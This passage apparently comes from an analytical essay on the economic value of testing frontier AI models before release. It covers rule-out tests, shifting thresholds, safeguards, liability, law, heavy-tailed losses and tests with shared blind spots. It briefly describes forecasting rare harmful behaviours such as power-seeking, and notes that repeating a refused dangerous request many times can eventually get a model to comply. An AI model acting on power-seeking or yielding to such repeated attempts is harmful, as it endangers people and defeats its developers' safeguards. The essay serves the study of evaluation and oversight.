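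After the April change, critical failures, such as lost data or dropped sessions, became more common. Adjusted for differences between reviewers, the rate rose from 2.8% in late March to a peak of 6.3% around 9 May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Zhang and Esposito read the spring figures as "a finding waiting for a repair". They also estimate that an evaluation goes out of date about five weeks after the last batch, with a plausible range of one to 21 weeks. By then, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed by as much as it did in April. More than 13 weeks passed between the first and second changes, so the firm depended on new batches to check whether an old finding still held.

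They say the pattern suggests that the firm was limited more by its capacity to make repairs than by a lack of information, but that a firm that prefers to bundle its changes into a few large updates would produce the same pattern. They also cannot measure how much the programme improved the agent, because they had no unevaluated part of the deployment to compare against.

The reviewers also scored versions still in development. Their average rating fell from 8.5 out of 10 in mid-May to 2.9 at the end of June, while engineers were reworking how the agent reconnected dropped calls. Ratings of the public version stayed flat, and the fault never reached applicants. The engineers undid part of the reconnection work on 23 June, but no entry in the change log cites an evaluation finding, and the firm kept no record of whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own testing prompted this. Under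 the Belfer Center's rule this would count as no response, even though the outcome is what a developer wants from a test before release.

Zara's faults were ordinary product failures, very different from catastrophic misuse. The study's theory applies to such misuse more easily than its results do. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluation has no gross value if repairs cannot depend on what it reveals, either because the firm has no capacity to make them or because it has fixed the schedule in advance. It also has none if the firm can repair everything at no cost, since the firm would do so whatever the evaluators found. Findings matter between these extremes. For example, a team with time for only one of two repairs gains from learning which fault is worse.

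### Findings that restricted access

Some findings have changed a release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its large increase in capabilities, and gave it only to partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of attempts in a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. According to Just Security, the UK institute independently judged the model's hacking abilities a "step up" from those of other frontier models. *Overview* attributes the restriction to these abilities, not to any requirement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

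Two months later Anthropic found a way to release a model of this kind more widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes one set of weights in two configurations. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Fable 5 is for the public and has classifiers, programs that detect requests on dangerous subjects. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks and about as well as Mythos 5 on most others.

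Safeguards like these reduce what a developer loses by acting on a flag. In the running example, the guarded release described earlier keeps 90% of the gain and removes 90% of the loss. If the developer uses it for every flagged model, the test is worth about $355m. That is slightly more than if the developer held every flagged model, because the developer no longer gives up the whole gain on 495 safe ones. A company under commercial pressure is also more likely to accept a 10% loss of revenue than a cancelled launch.

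Two prominent decisions by one company do not show how likely developers in general are to act on findings, and published policies are a poor guide to what a company will do next. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve developers and finds commitments so vague that it is hard to predict what a company will do or tell whether it kept its word. A company that adopted every best practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five leading companies, but some still lacked numerical thresholds or did not make clear who decides. The institute urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from commitments to pause.

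This kind of vagueness affects individual tests too. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises OpenAI for not stating which results on its biological tests would have changed its conclusion. The campaign group behind Model Republic, which tracks changes to company safety policies, sees a pattern of companies failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

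### When every model passes the rule-out test

A test can stop being useful even to a developer that is willing to act on its findings. A rule-out test is evidence of safety only if the model fails it. Its designers choose tasks that any dangerous model could complete, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous in that way. But passing could mean either that the model is dangerous or that it is just good at those tasks.

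Suppose 95% of dangerous models complete the tasks and only 5% of safe ones do. With the other figures of the running example, holding every model that completes them avoids $475m in losses and gives up $49.5m in gains, a net value of about $426m. As models improve, more of the safe ones complete the tasks too. Once 48% of them do, the gains given up equal the losses avoided, and the test is worth nothing, even though it still catches 95% of dangerous models.

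Anthropic reached roughly this point with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A model would cross one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists the automated tests it had used to rule this out. In one, the model had to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Opus 4.6, using experimental tools, made it 427 times faster. In another, it sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, when the test's threshold was fourfold. It still fell short on a few tasks, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the policy threshold.

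Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Several of those five had given other answers that seemed to contradict these, so Anthropic contacted all five. It found that each had either been thinking of a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and it reported the final count of staff who held either view as zero out of 16.

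The follow-up was reasonable, given the inconsistencies, but Anthropic didn't describe a similar check on the eleven people whose answers favoured the lower risk level. Rechecking only the answers that raise an alarm removes false alarms but cannot uncover a missed danger, so it can lower sensitivity. The panel was also small, and its sixteen members had an interest in the result because they were colleagues of the people releasing the model. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model, and expected models to cross it in the near future.

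Developers can also change their thresholds. In a trial of the same model, Opus 4.6, biologists used it to write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. In earlier rounds, Anthropic would have treated an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors as an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Participants using the model averaged 6.6 errors, above both thresholds, but an average of three would have triggered the warning under the old threshold and not under the new one. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on thresholds before anyone sees the scores because such changes can decide the result.

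### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

Under Anthropic's policy, a different answer from the staff in that survey would have changed little. If the model had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet a security standard and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Opus 4.6 already met the security standard. Anthropic had also promised such a written case for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, to avoid relying on difficult and subjective judgments of capability. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

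Taking the same precaution whatever the result is a sensible response to a test that has become hard to interpret, but it makes running the test again less valuable. Zhang and Esposito's theorem applies because the developer's response doesn't depend on the result. The running example showed a milder form of this effect, in which safeguards that reliably removed 90% of the harm cut the value of the capability test from $350m to about $4m.

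The outcome then depends on the safeguards working. If there is a 10% chance that they stop none of the harm, guarded release is worth $796m instead of $841m. The capability test is worth about $45m again, because the developer should now hold a flagged model instead of trusting the safeguards. A perfect check of the safeguards, with free repair of any that failed, would also be worth $45m, and after it the value of the capability test would fall back to about $4m. Precautions therefore move the value of testing from the model to its safeguards, so it matters that the UK institute could not check GPT-5.5's safeguards, the part of the release on which safety most depended.

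Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards through internal and external red teaming and judged its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

### When the developer bears part of the loss

A company may have an informative test and a workable response but still prefer to release the model, because others would bear much of the loss and a company cannot pay out more than it owns. In the running example, a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss has no use for the test. The test becomes more valuable to the developer as the developer's share of the loss grows, assuming it still receives the whole $1bn gain from a safe model.

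| Share of the loss borne | Best response to a flag, for the developer | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Release | $0 |
| 12.4% | Either | $0 |
| 20% | Hold | $30.5m |
| 50% | Hold | $150.5m |
| 100% | Hold | $350.5m |

The test has value for the developer only once the developer bears more than 12.4% of the damage, or about $6.2bn. At 20%, the developer would hold flagged models, as society would want, but would pay at most $30.5m for the test. It would not buy a $100m test, even though the test would prevent far more than $100m in damage.

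Developers may also capture only part of the benefit, which the calculation leaves out. If the developer received a tenth of the gain and bore a tenth of the loss, its break-even probability would return to 1.96% and it would hold back flagged models, but it would still value the test at only $35m. A company that shares both gains and losses with the public can therefore make the right release decision but spend too little on testing. If it instead keeps the gains and passes the losses on to the public, it gets both the release decision and the testing budget wrong.

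### What the law requires

A legal duty to act on findings would not solve the problem by itself, because it could discourage testing. For the developer that bears 10% of the loss, releasing a flagged model is worth about $165m on average, so a larger penalty would lead it to withhold the model. But testing would then cost it $9.5m per model in lost profit, even if the test itself were free, so it would do better not to test. For such a company, a duty to act works only when combined with a duty to test, or with enough liability to make the test worth buying.

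No American law yet combines the two. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy without setting fixed rules too early. The law should make ignored findings easier to see and may reveal some of the responses missing from the Belfer Center's count, but the company still decides what would stop a release.

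Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, as MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports. A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations. It can make a company more likely to act on a finding if the company has bound itself to do so, but it adds little if the commitment is vague.

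The European Union comes closer to requiring both. Since August 2025, its AI Act has obliged developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. A code of practice sets out how they can comply, and METR (2025) based a template on it. The template covers determining whether the risk is acceptable, standards for the resources evaluators need, safety and security mitigations, independent external assessors, and readiness for serious incidents. A developer that sets its own criteria for acceptable risk can still set them loosely, so the effect of these rules depends heavily on whether regulators challenge those criteria.

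In the United States, testing remains voluntary at the federal level. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities and asks participating developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they do not depend on developers' money.

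According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three major proposals in Congress would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the company that profits from the model would no longer decide whether to release it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In the running example, if liability raised the developer's share of the loss from 10% to 20%, the developer would hold every flagged model, though it would still pay less than a tenth of what the test is worth to society.

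## Rare and extreme losses

In the running example, a dangerous model causes $50bn of damage on average. A car insurer can estimate the average damage from a crash well because it has paid for many crashes and no single one changes the total much. With AI, one disaster could cost more than all the others put together, and the average would then depend on an event that nobody has seen.

### When past losses mislead

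A heavy-tailed loss is one whose average comes mostly from rare, extreme outcomes. A common model of such losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss larger than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α, for any x above m.

Here m is the smallest possible loss, and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. A loss ten times as large is a hundred times less likely if α is 2, but only ten times less likely if α is 1. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

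Sorting losses into bands, such as $1bn to $10bn and $10bn to $100bn, shows why the average is infinite when α is 1. Losses in each band are ten times rarer than those in the band below, but ten times larger. Every band therefore adds the same amount to the average, about 2.3 times m, and there are infinitely many bands. When α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the average is 2m.

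Past losses can mislead even when the average is finite. If α is 1.1 and the smallest loss is $1bn, the true average is $11bn, but half of all losses are below $1.9bn, and about two-thirds of the average comes from the worst 1% of losses. A record of 50 losses has a 60% chance of including none of that worst 1%. Such a record would average about $3.8bn, roughly a third of the true average. When α is 1 or less, a longer record doesn't solve the problem, because its average tends to keep rising as larger losses occur.

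Frontier AI has almost no record of losses to average. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that analysts cannot even list the disasters they should assign probabilities to. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it had them estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

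Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to temper both excessive pessimism and complacency, because writing out every step of a scenario may show that it is implausible. They support the proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. A developer could use the underwriters' figures as the loss in the calculation, but nobody could check the figures for the worst scenarios against experience.

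### A loss of $10 trillion

Suppose the loss from a dangerous model is $10 trillion instead of $50bn, and everything else in the running example stays the same. Releasing the model untested has an expected value of $990m − $100bn, so the developer should hold it back. Perfect information would help only by letting the developer release the model if it is safe. The EVPI is therefore $990m, less than twice what it was before, although the loss is 200 times as large. However large the loss, a test can't be worth more than the expected benefit of the release it allows.

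The break-even probability of danger falls from 1.96% to about 0.01% (1 in 10,001). A model that passes the 80%-sensitive test still has a 0.21% chance of being dangerous, about 21 times the break-even level. The developer would hold back the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. Adding enough copies of the test would eventually give testing some value if their errors are independent.

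| Copies of the test | Chance of danger if all clear the model | Best action if all clear it | EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | Hold | $0 |
| 2 | 0.045% | Hold | $0 |
| 3 | 0.0094% | Release | $49m |
| 4 | 0.0020% | Release | $646m |
| 5 | 0.0004% | Release | $734m |

A clear result is 4.75 times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, so each clear result divides the odds of danger by 4.75. The developer starts at odds of 1 to 99 and needs odds of 1 to 10,000 to justify release, a reduction by a factor of about 101. Two clear results divide the odds by 23 and three by 107. Three copies of the test are worth so little because they bring the odds only just below the threshold. A fourth cuts the expected loss from released dangerous models from $800m to $160m per model tested, and reduces the expected gain from safe models by only $42m. These figures assume that the tests'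 errors are independent. If even one in a hundred dangerous models passed every test for a shared reason, no number of tests would justify release.

Larger stakes make a test more valuable only up to a point. With a prior of 1%, a single copy of the test is worth nothing if the loss is below about $6bn, because the developer would release even a flagged model. Its value peaks at about $743m when the loss is $99bn and the developer is indifferent between releasing and holding. The value then falls to zero at a loss of about $470bn, because the developer would hold the model even after a clear result.

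This weakens the argument that high stakes must make testing worthwhile, but only for developers that would hold an untested model. Suppose a company would release the model anyway, either despite its own calculations or because others would bear the loss, but would hold it if a test flagged it. The same single test would then prevent about $80bn of expected loss per model. Holding every model would be better still, because testing would leave $20bn of expected loss, but a test can be very valuable to the public when a developer would otherwise release a model it should hold.

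### Why the first tests can be worth nothing

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value. Chade and Schlee (2001) explain and extend the result in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. They consider someone who can buy any quantity of information. If the first small amount is worth nothing but a larger amount is worth something, the value must rise at an increasing rate over some range, instead of showing diminishing returns throughout.

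A little information barely changes the buyer's beliefs, so it barely changes the best action, and small adjustments near the best action gain almost nothing. When there are only two actions, information has no value unless it can move the buyer's belief across the break-even line. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5% carries some information as soon as its sensitivity exceeds 5%. But when the potential loss is $50bn, the test has no value until its sensitivity passes 9.9%, and when it is $10 trillion, the sensitivity must pass 99%.

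The result can fail in two ways that matter for testing. The buyer may start out indifferent between two actions, so that even slight evidence can settle the choice, or a small amount of information may sometimes be conclusive. Suppose an hour of red teaming finds a real danger in only 1% of dangerous models but never raises a false alarm. If the loss would be $50bn, the developer releases by default, and the hour is worth 1% of the $500m expected loss, or $5m. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the hour is worth nothing, because the developer is already withholding the model and would need evidence of safety to release it.

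How common this pattern is depends partly on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer's *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) finds that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another almost never does. De Lara and Gilotte's *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2007) identifies a property of the information alone that makes the first small amount worthless, whatever the buyer's preferences. When the unit is one more independent observation, the value of each extra unit eventually falls, but Chade and Schlee give an example in which it rises at every sample size.

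A developer buys whole tests, so it should judge a set of tests by their combined value, not by the first test alone. At $40m a copy, a developer facing a $10 trillion loss would buy nothing if it looked only one purchase ahead, but buying four copies would give an ENBS of $486m. Chade and Schlee likewise conclude that, in markets generally, people do not buy small quantities of information, and demand for it jumps at some price instead of rising smoothly as the price falls.

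### When holding is dangerous too

The example assumes that holding a model is safe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies rules for slowing AI development when delay is also dangerous because a rival may take the lead. Gan uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country's most capable models stopped improving. A pause also leaves the danger from models already in use, though it removes the danger of moving to a stronger one.

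Suppose holding the model back adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from some other source, and releasing it avoids that added risk. Holding now has an expected cost of $50bn. The developer should still hold an untested model, because its 1% chance of being dangerous is larger than the added 0.5 percentage points. But a clear test result lowers that chance to 0.21%, so the developer should release a cleared model. The single test, worthless before, is now worth about $28bn.

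Extreme stakes make this weak test valuable because releasing the model and holding it both risk a disaster of the same size. The $1bn gain hardly matters by comparison, so the developer mainly compares the probability of disaster under each choice. The chance of danger is about 0.2% after a clear result and 13.9% after a flag, so the test can change the decision if the risk added by holding lies between those figures.

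The risk added by waiting is therefore a crucial input, and nobody knows it well. A developer that wants to release has a reason to overstate it. It also varies between developers, since a company far behind its rivals has no lead to lose.

### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that extreme losses can overwhelm ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He asked how much consumption society should give up today to guarantee one more unit in the distant future. The answer depends on how poor people might be then, because an extra unit is worth far more to someone who has almost nothing.

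Weitzman's argument has four steps:

1. Future economic growth varies randomly, for example along a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. People must estimate the width from a limited number of observations, which include few or no extreme events.
3. Averaging over the possible widths gives a new curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has heavier tails.
4. As outcomes get worse, their probability shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows.

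The amount that society should give up is then infinite, however many observations it has. To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of losing civilisation. The dismal theorem is that the answer grows without limit as the value placed on civilisation rises. Any finite answer therefore depends heavily on a value that nobody knows. If it is 100 times a year's consumption, a proper analysis must consider losing up to 99% of consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, up to 99.9%.

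William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) develops this into several objections, including that a heavy tail alone is not enough. The tail must be very heavy, or people must be very averse to risk. Nordhaus measured falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and found tail exponents mostly between 2 and 4.5. With an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if people were more averse to risk than researchers normally observe. This is reassuring about wars and depressions, but it is weaker evidence about a disaster unlike any of them.

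Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's assumptions have an absurd consequence. They imply that society should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. In practice, people accept some tiny risks of extinction when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

Other critics, including Christopher Costello and colleagues, showed that putting an upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity. Nordhaus uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to derive a limit of about 12°C for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had anticipated this objection and answered that a limit only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the limit is set. An AI developer has no comparable data from which to derive a limit. It can cap the loss at the value of everything people have, but someone must still decide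 what that value is.

For a release decision, the most important objection is that the theorem contains no policy choice. The best action can be clear even when the loss has no finite average. Nordhaus suggests repeating an analysis with ever rarer events included, to see whether the decision stops changing. The table below does this for the running example, using a very heavy-tailed loss with a minimum of $1bn and an α of 0.5. Any loss above the limit counts as equal to the limit.

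| Largest loss counted | Average loss | Default | Value of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $19bn | Release | $103m |
| $1 trillion | $62bn | Release | $448m |
| $10 trillion | $199bn | Hold | $543m |
| $100 trillion | $631bn | Hold | $0 |
| $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion | Hold | $0 |

The average loss keeps changing as the analyst includes larger losses, but the default decision does not. Once the analyst counts losses above $2.5 trillion, the default is to hold the model, and it stays that way when larger losses are included. Weitzman's warning still applies in the middle of the table, where an analyst who ignored losses above $1 trillion as too speculative would release the model.

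If releasing a model and holding it back both carry a loss with no finite average, subtracting one expected value from the other gives no answer, and the developer has to compare the probabilities of the two losses instead. If the developer treated the loss from release as unlimited and holding as safe, it would never release any model, as in the asteroid problem, because every real test leaves some chance of danger.

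### What a clean record can prove

For the $10 trillion loss, the developer needed the chance of danger to be below 1 in 10,000. Counting successful trials is a very slow way to show that a probability is that low. If each use of a model fails with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n uses without a failure.

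For a model that people use a billion times a day, a test of 10,000 typical requests with no failures is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day. After a million trials without a failure, the upper bound is 3,000 failures a day. To lower it to one a day, testers would need 3 billion trials without a failure. To lower it to one a year, they would need about 1.1 trillion, which is as many requests as the model's users make in three years.

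*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined this problem in conventional software. It considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

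Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running for as long again. That observer would have to see a billion hours without failure to give even odds of a billion more. Anyone who claims such reliability after a short test relies almost entirely on what they believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini accept that strong prior beliefs can be reasonable, but want scientific grounds for them.

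A developer's good record with earlier models is only modest evidence that the next one will be safe. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior view of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe releases, the chance that the next is unsafe would be one in twelve. Even this estimate assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and a more capable model may differ in ways that affect its safety.

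Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures show up first and the rarer ones remain. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. Butler and Finelli studied one program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% after six repairs. Extrapolating from that progress, they estimated that the program would need 23 repairs to become reliable enough for a life-critical system, and that finding the fault for the last repair would take about 340,000 years.

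AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas aircraft engineers could seldom afford to test more than ten copies of a system. But a person or program must judge each answer, and a judge that misses one harmful answer in a hundred thousand can miss the failures the test is meant to find. The trials must also resemble real use, including by attackers who search for the requests most likely to make the model fail rather than sending typical ones.

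The 3/n rule also limits only how often failures happen, not how bad they are. Three billion clean trials would be strong evidence about everyday errors, but would not rule out one failure a day in a model used a billion times a day, and a single failure could help someone start an epidemic.

### Forecasting failures that no test has seen

Testers can learn more from each trial by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each request would produce a particular harmful output, even when that output is too unlikely to appear in a single try. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the sample to estimate the highest probability among many more requests. Flood engineers use similar mathematics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades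 of river levels.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested. In the example above, a thousandfold extrapolation from a million test requests would cover one day's use. Covering a year's use would require a 365,000-fold extrapolation, far beyond the range they checked.

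The method assumes that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the pattern among the highest probabilities continues beyond the sample. The first assumption fails if attackers invent a new kind of request. The second faces a milder form of the problem Weitzman described, since a finite sample contains little information about the far tail. Testers must also know which harmful behaviour to look for. Within those limits, the method improves on counting failures, because testers can get a warning even from a sample with no failures.

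A simpler way to find hidden failures is to repeat the same request many times. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting the model to comply at least once. Testers who ask once and record a refusal would miss this risk.

### When no single prior is defensible

A clean record proves little about rare disasters, so the prior matters a great deal, and experts may disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, shows how to value information over a set of priors. One approach is to calculate the value under each prior and report the lowest and highest results. If the lowest exceeds the cost of the test, the test is worth running under every prior, and if the highest is below the cost, it is worth running under none. If the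 cost lies in between, the answer depends on the choice of prior, which the evidence does not settle.

In the running example, with a loss of $50bn and priors from 0.5% to 5%, the single test is worth between $150m and $735m. A developer should buy it at $100m and refuse it at $800m whichever prior in that range is right, but at $300m the decision depends on the prior.

Checking only the lowest and highest priors can misstate what the test is worth. With priors from 0.1% to 10%, the test is worth nothing at either end but up to $735m in between. Iskandar found a similar gap in an example comparing two ways of managing the side effects of chemotherapy. The value of perfect information was at most £349 per patient under the twelve original sets of assumptions, but £514 under a mixture of two of them.

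A second approach is to choose a rule for acting under uncertainty and ask how much information is worth to someone who follows it. A cautious developer might judge each plan by its expected value under the worst prior in the set. With priors from 0.5% to 5%, this developer would hold an untested model but release one that passed the test, and the test would be worth $403m. If the range extended to 10%, releasing even a model that passed would have a negative expected value in the worst case, so the test would be worth nothing.

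The two approaches measure different things, and the cautious value can exceed every ordinary value. In Iskandar's simplest example, someone who knows nothing about the odds must bet on one of two outcomes, winning 1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. Under any single prior, learning the outcome first is worth at most 1. Under the worst-case rule it is worth 2, because it raises the guaranteed payoff from −1 to 1. The difference disappears if the person can choose a bet by flipping a fair coin.

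A regulator may want a promise that holds for every plausible value of an unknown, rather than an estimate of what information about it is worth. Gan calculates what such a promise would require for a limit on the monthly risk of losing control of AI. In one scenario, safety research must make the final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would otherwise be. At the expected rate of progress, this takes 17.2 months with all computing power devoted to safety. Development can take at most 30 months in total because a rival is in pursuit. The promise is therefore impossible to keep if safety research is less than 57% as productive as expected, and the real threshold is higher because development needs computing power too. The scenario uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, so the useful part is the method, which shows how wrong the estimate can be before the promise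 fails.

By the same reasoning, if holding the model back is safe, a single 80%-sensitive test for the $10 trillion loss can change the decision only for someone whose prior probability of danger is between about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 2,100. Someone with a higher prior needs much stronger evidence before releasing the model, and someone with a lower one would release it even after a flag.

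## Tests that miss the same things

Three copies of the test were enough to justify releasing a model that might cause a $10 trillion loss, but only because the calculation assumed that the copies' errors were independent. Errors in tests of AI models seldom are. Testers at different organisations worry about similar dangers and often use the same software, so a dangerous model that gets past one tester is more likely to get past the others.

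### What correlated sources are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much decision-makers lose when their sources tend to err together. Suppose n sources each estimate the same quantity, such as how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack. Each estimate's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical.

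Suppose the developer averages the estimates. To find the variance of the average, add up the n variances of σ² and the n(n − 1) covariances of rσ², then divide by n²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of k independent sources has a variance of σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

So n correlated sources are worth k independent ones. As n grows, k approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, because averaging shrinks the part of the error specific to each source towards zero but does not reduce the part that all the sources share.

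| Number of sources | Independent sources they are worth if r = 0.2 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |
| No limit | 5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second source adds the equivalent of a third of an independent source, and the next 98 together add about two-thirds. Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of each further source can fall very quickly, and that the total can stay well below the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) however many sources the decision-maker consults.

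### A danger that no test reaches

The formula suits averaged estimates. A developer deciding whether to release a model worries instead that a few dangerous models will get past every test. A shared blind spot is a kind of danger that every test in a set misses for the same reason.

Suppose 2% of dangerous models fall into such a blind spot, where no available test can tell them from safe ones, and each copy of the test still catches 80% of dangerous models overall. In the running example, 2% of the $500m expected loss, or $10m, remains however many tests the developer buys, even if every test is perfect outside the blind spot.

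The effect on the value of testing is small. Five copies are worth about $466m, compared with $474m if their misses are unrelated. The effect on how safe a model can be shown to be is much larger:

| Clear results in a row | Chance of danger if misses are unrelated | Chance of danger with a 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| 2 | 0.045% | 0.058% |
| 3 | 0.0094% | 0.027% |
| 4 | 0.0020% | 0.022% |
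| 5 | 0.0004% | 0.020% |
| Any number | Approaches zero | Never below 0.020% |

If 9,900 of 10,000 models are safe and two are dangerous in a way that no test can detect, a model that passes every test still has at least a 2 in 9,902 chance of being dangerous, or about 1 in 5,000. That is easily low enough to justify release if a dangerous model would cause a loss of $50bn. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the chance must be below 1 in 10,001, so no number of these tests can justify release.

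This would be hard to detect from a measured correlation. With a 2% blind spot, the correlation between two tests' misses is only about 0.07. By the formula, a large set of tests would then be equivalent to up to 14 independent ones, and three independent tests would be enough to justify release. It is therefore more useful to model safety tests as sharing a blind spot than as having an average correlation, because the worst losses come from the few AI models that every test misses.

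A larger blind spot also makes a second test worth less when the stakes are lower. If the blind spot covers 10% of dangerous models, which is about half of those each test misses, a second copy of the test adds less than $2m in the running example instead of $33m. A third would still be worth having as a tie-breaker, and the three together would be worth $426m instead of $441m.

The size of a blind spot shared by every test is hard to measure. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wanted 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of dangerous models escape every test would need to run the tests on 150 models known to be dangerous, and at least one test would have to catch each model. Those models would also have to resemble the dangerous models that training might produce by accident. That is hard to ensure, because researchers who deliberately train models to misbehave can only build in dangers they have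 already thought of.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately, then running every version and using the majority output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have begun trying it again because language models make extra versions cheap. The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs.

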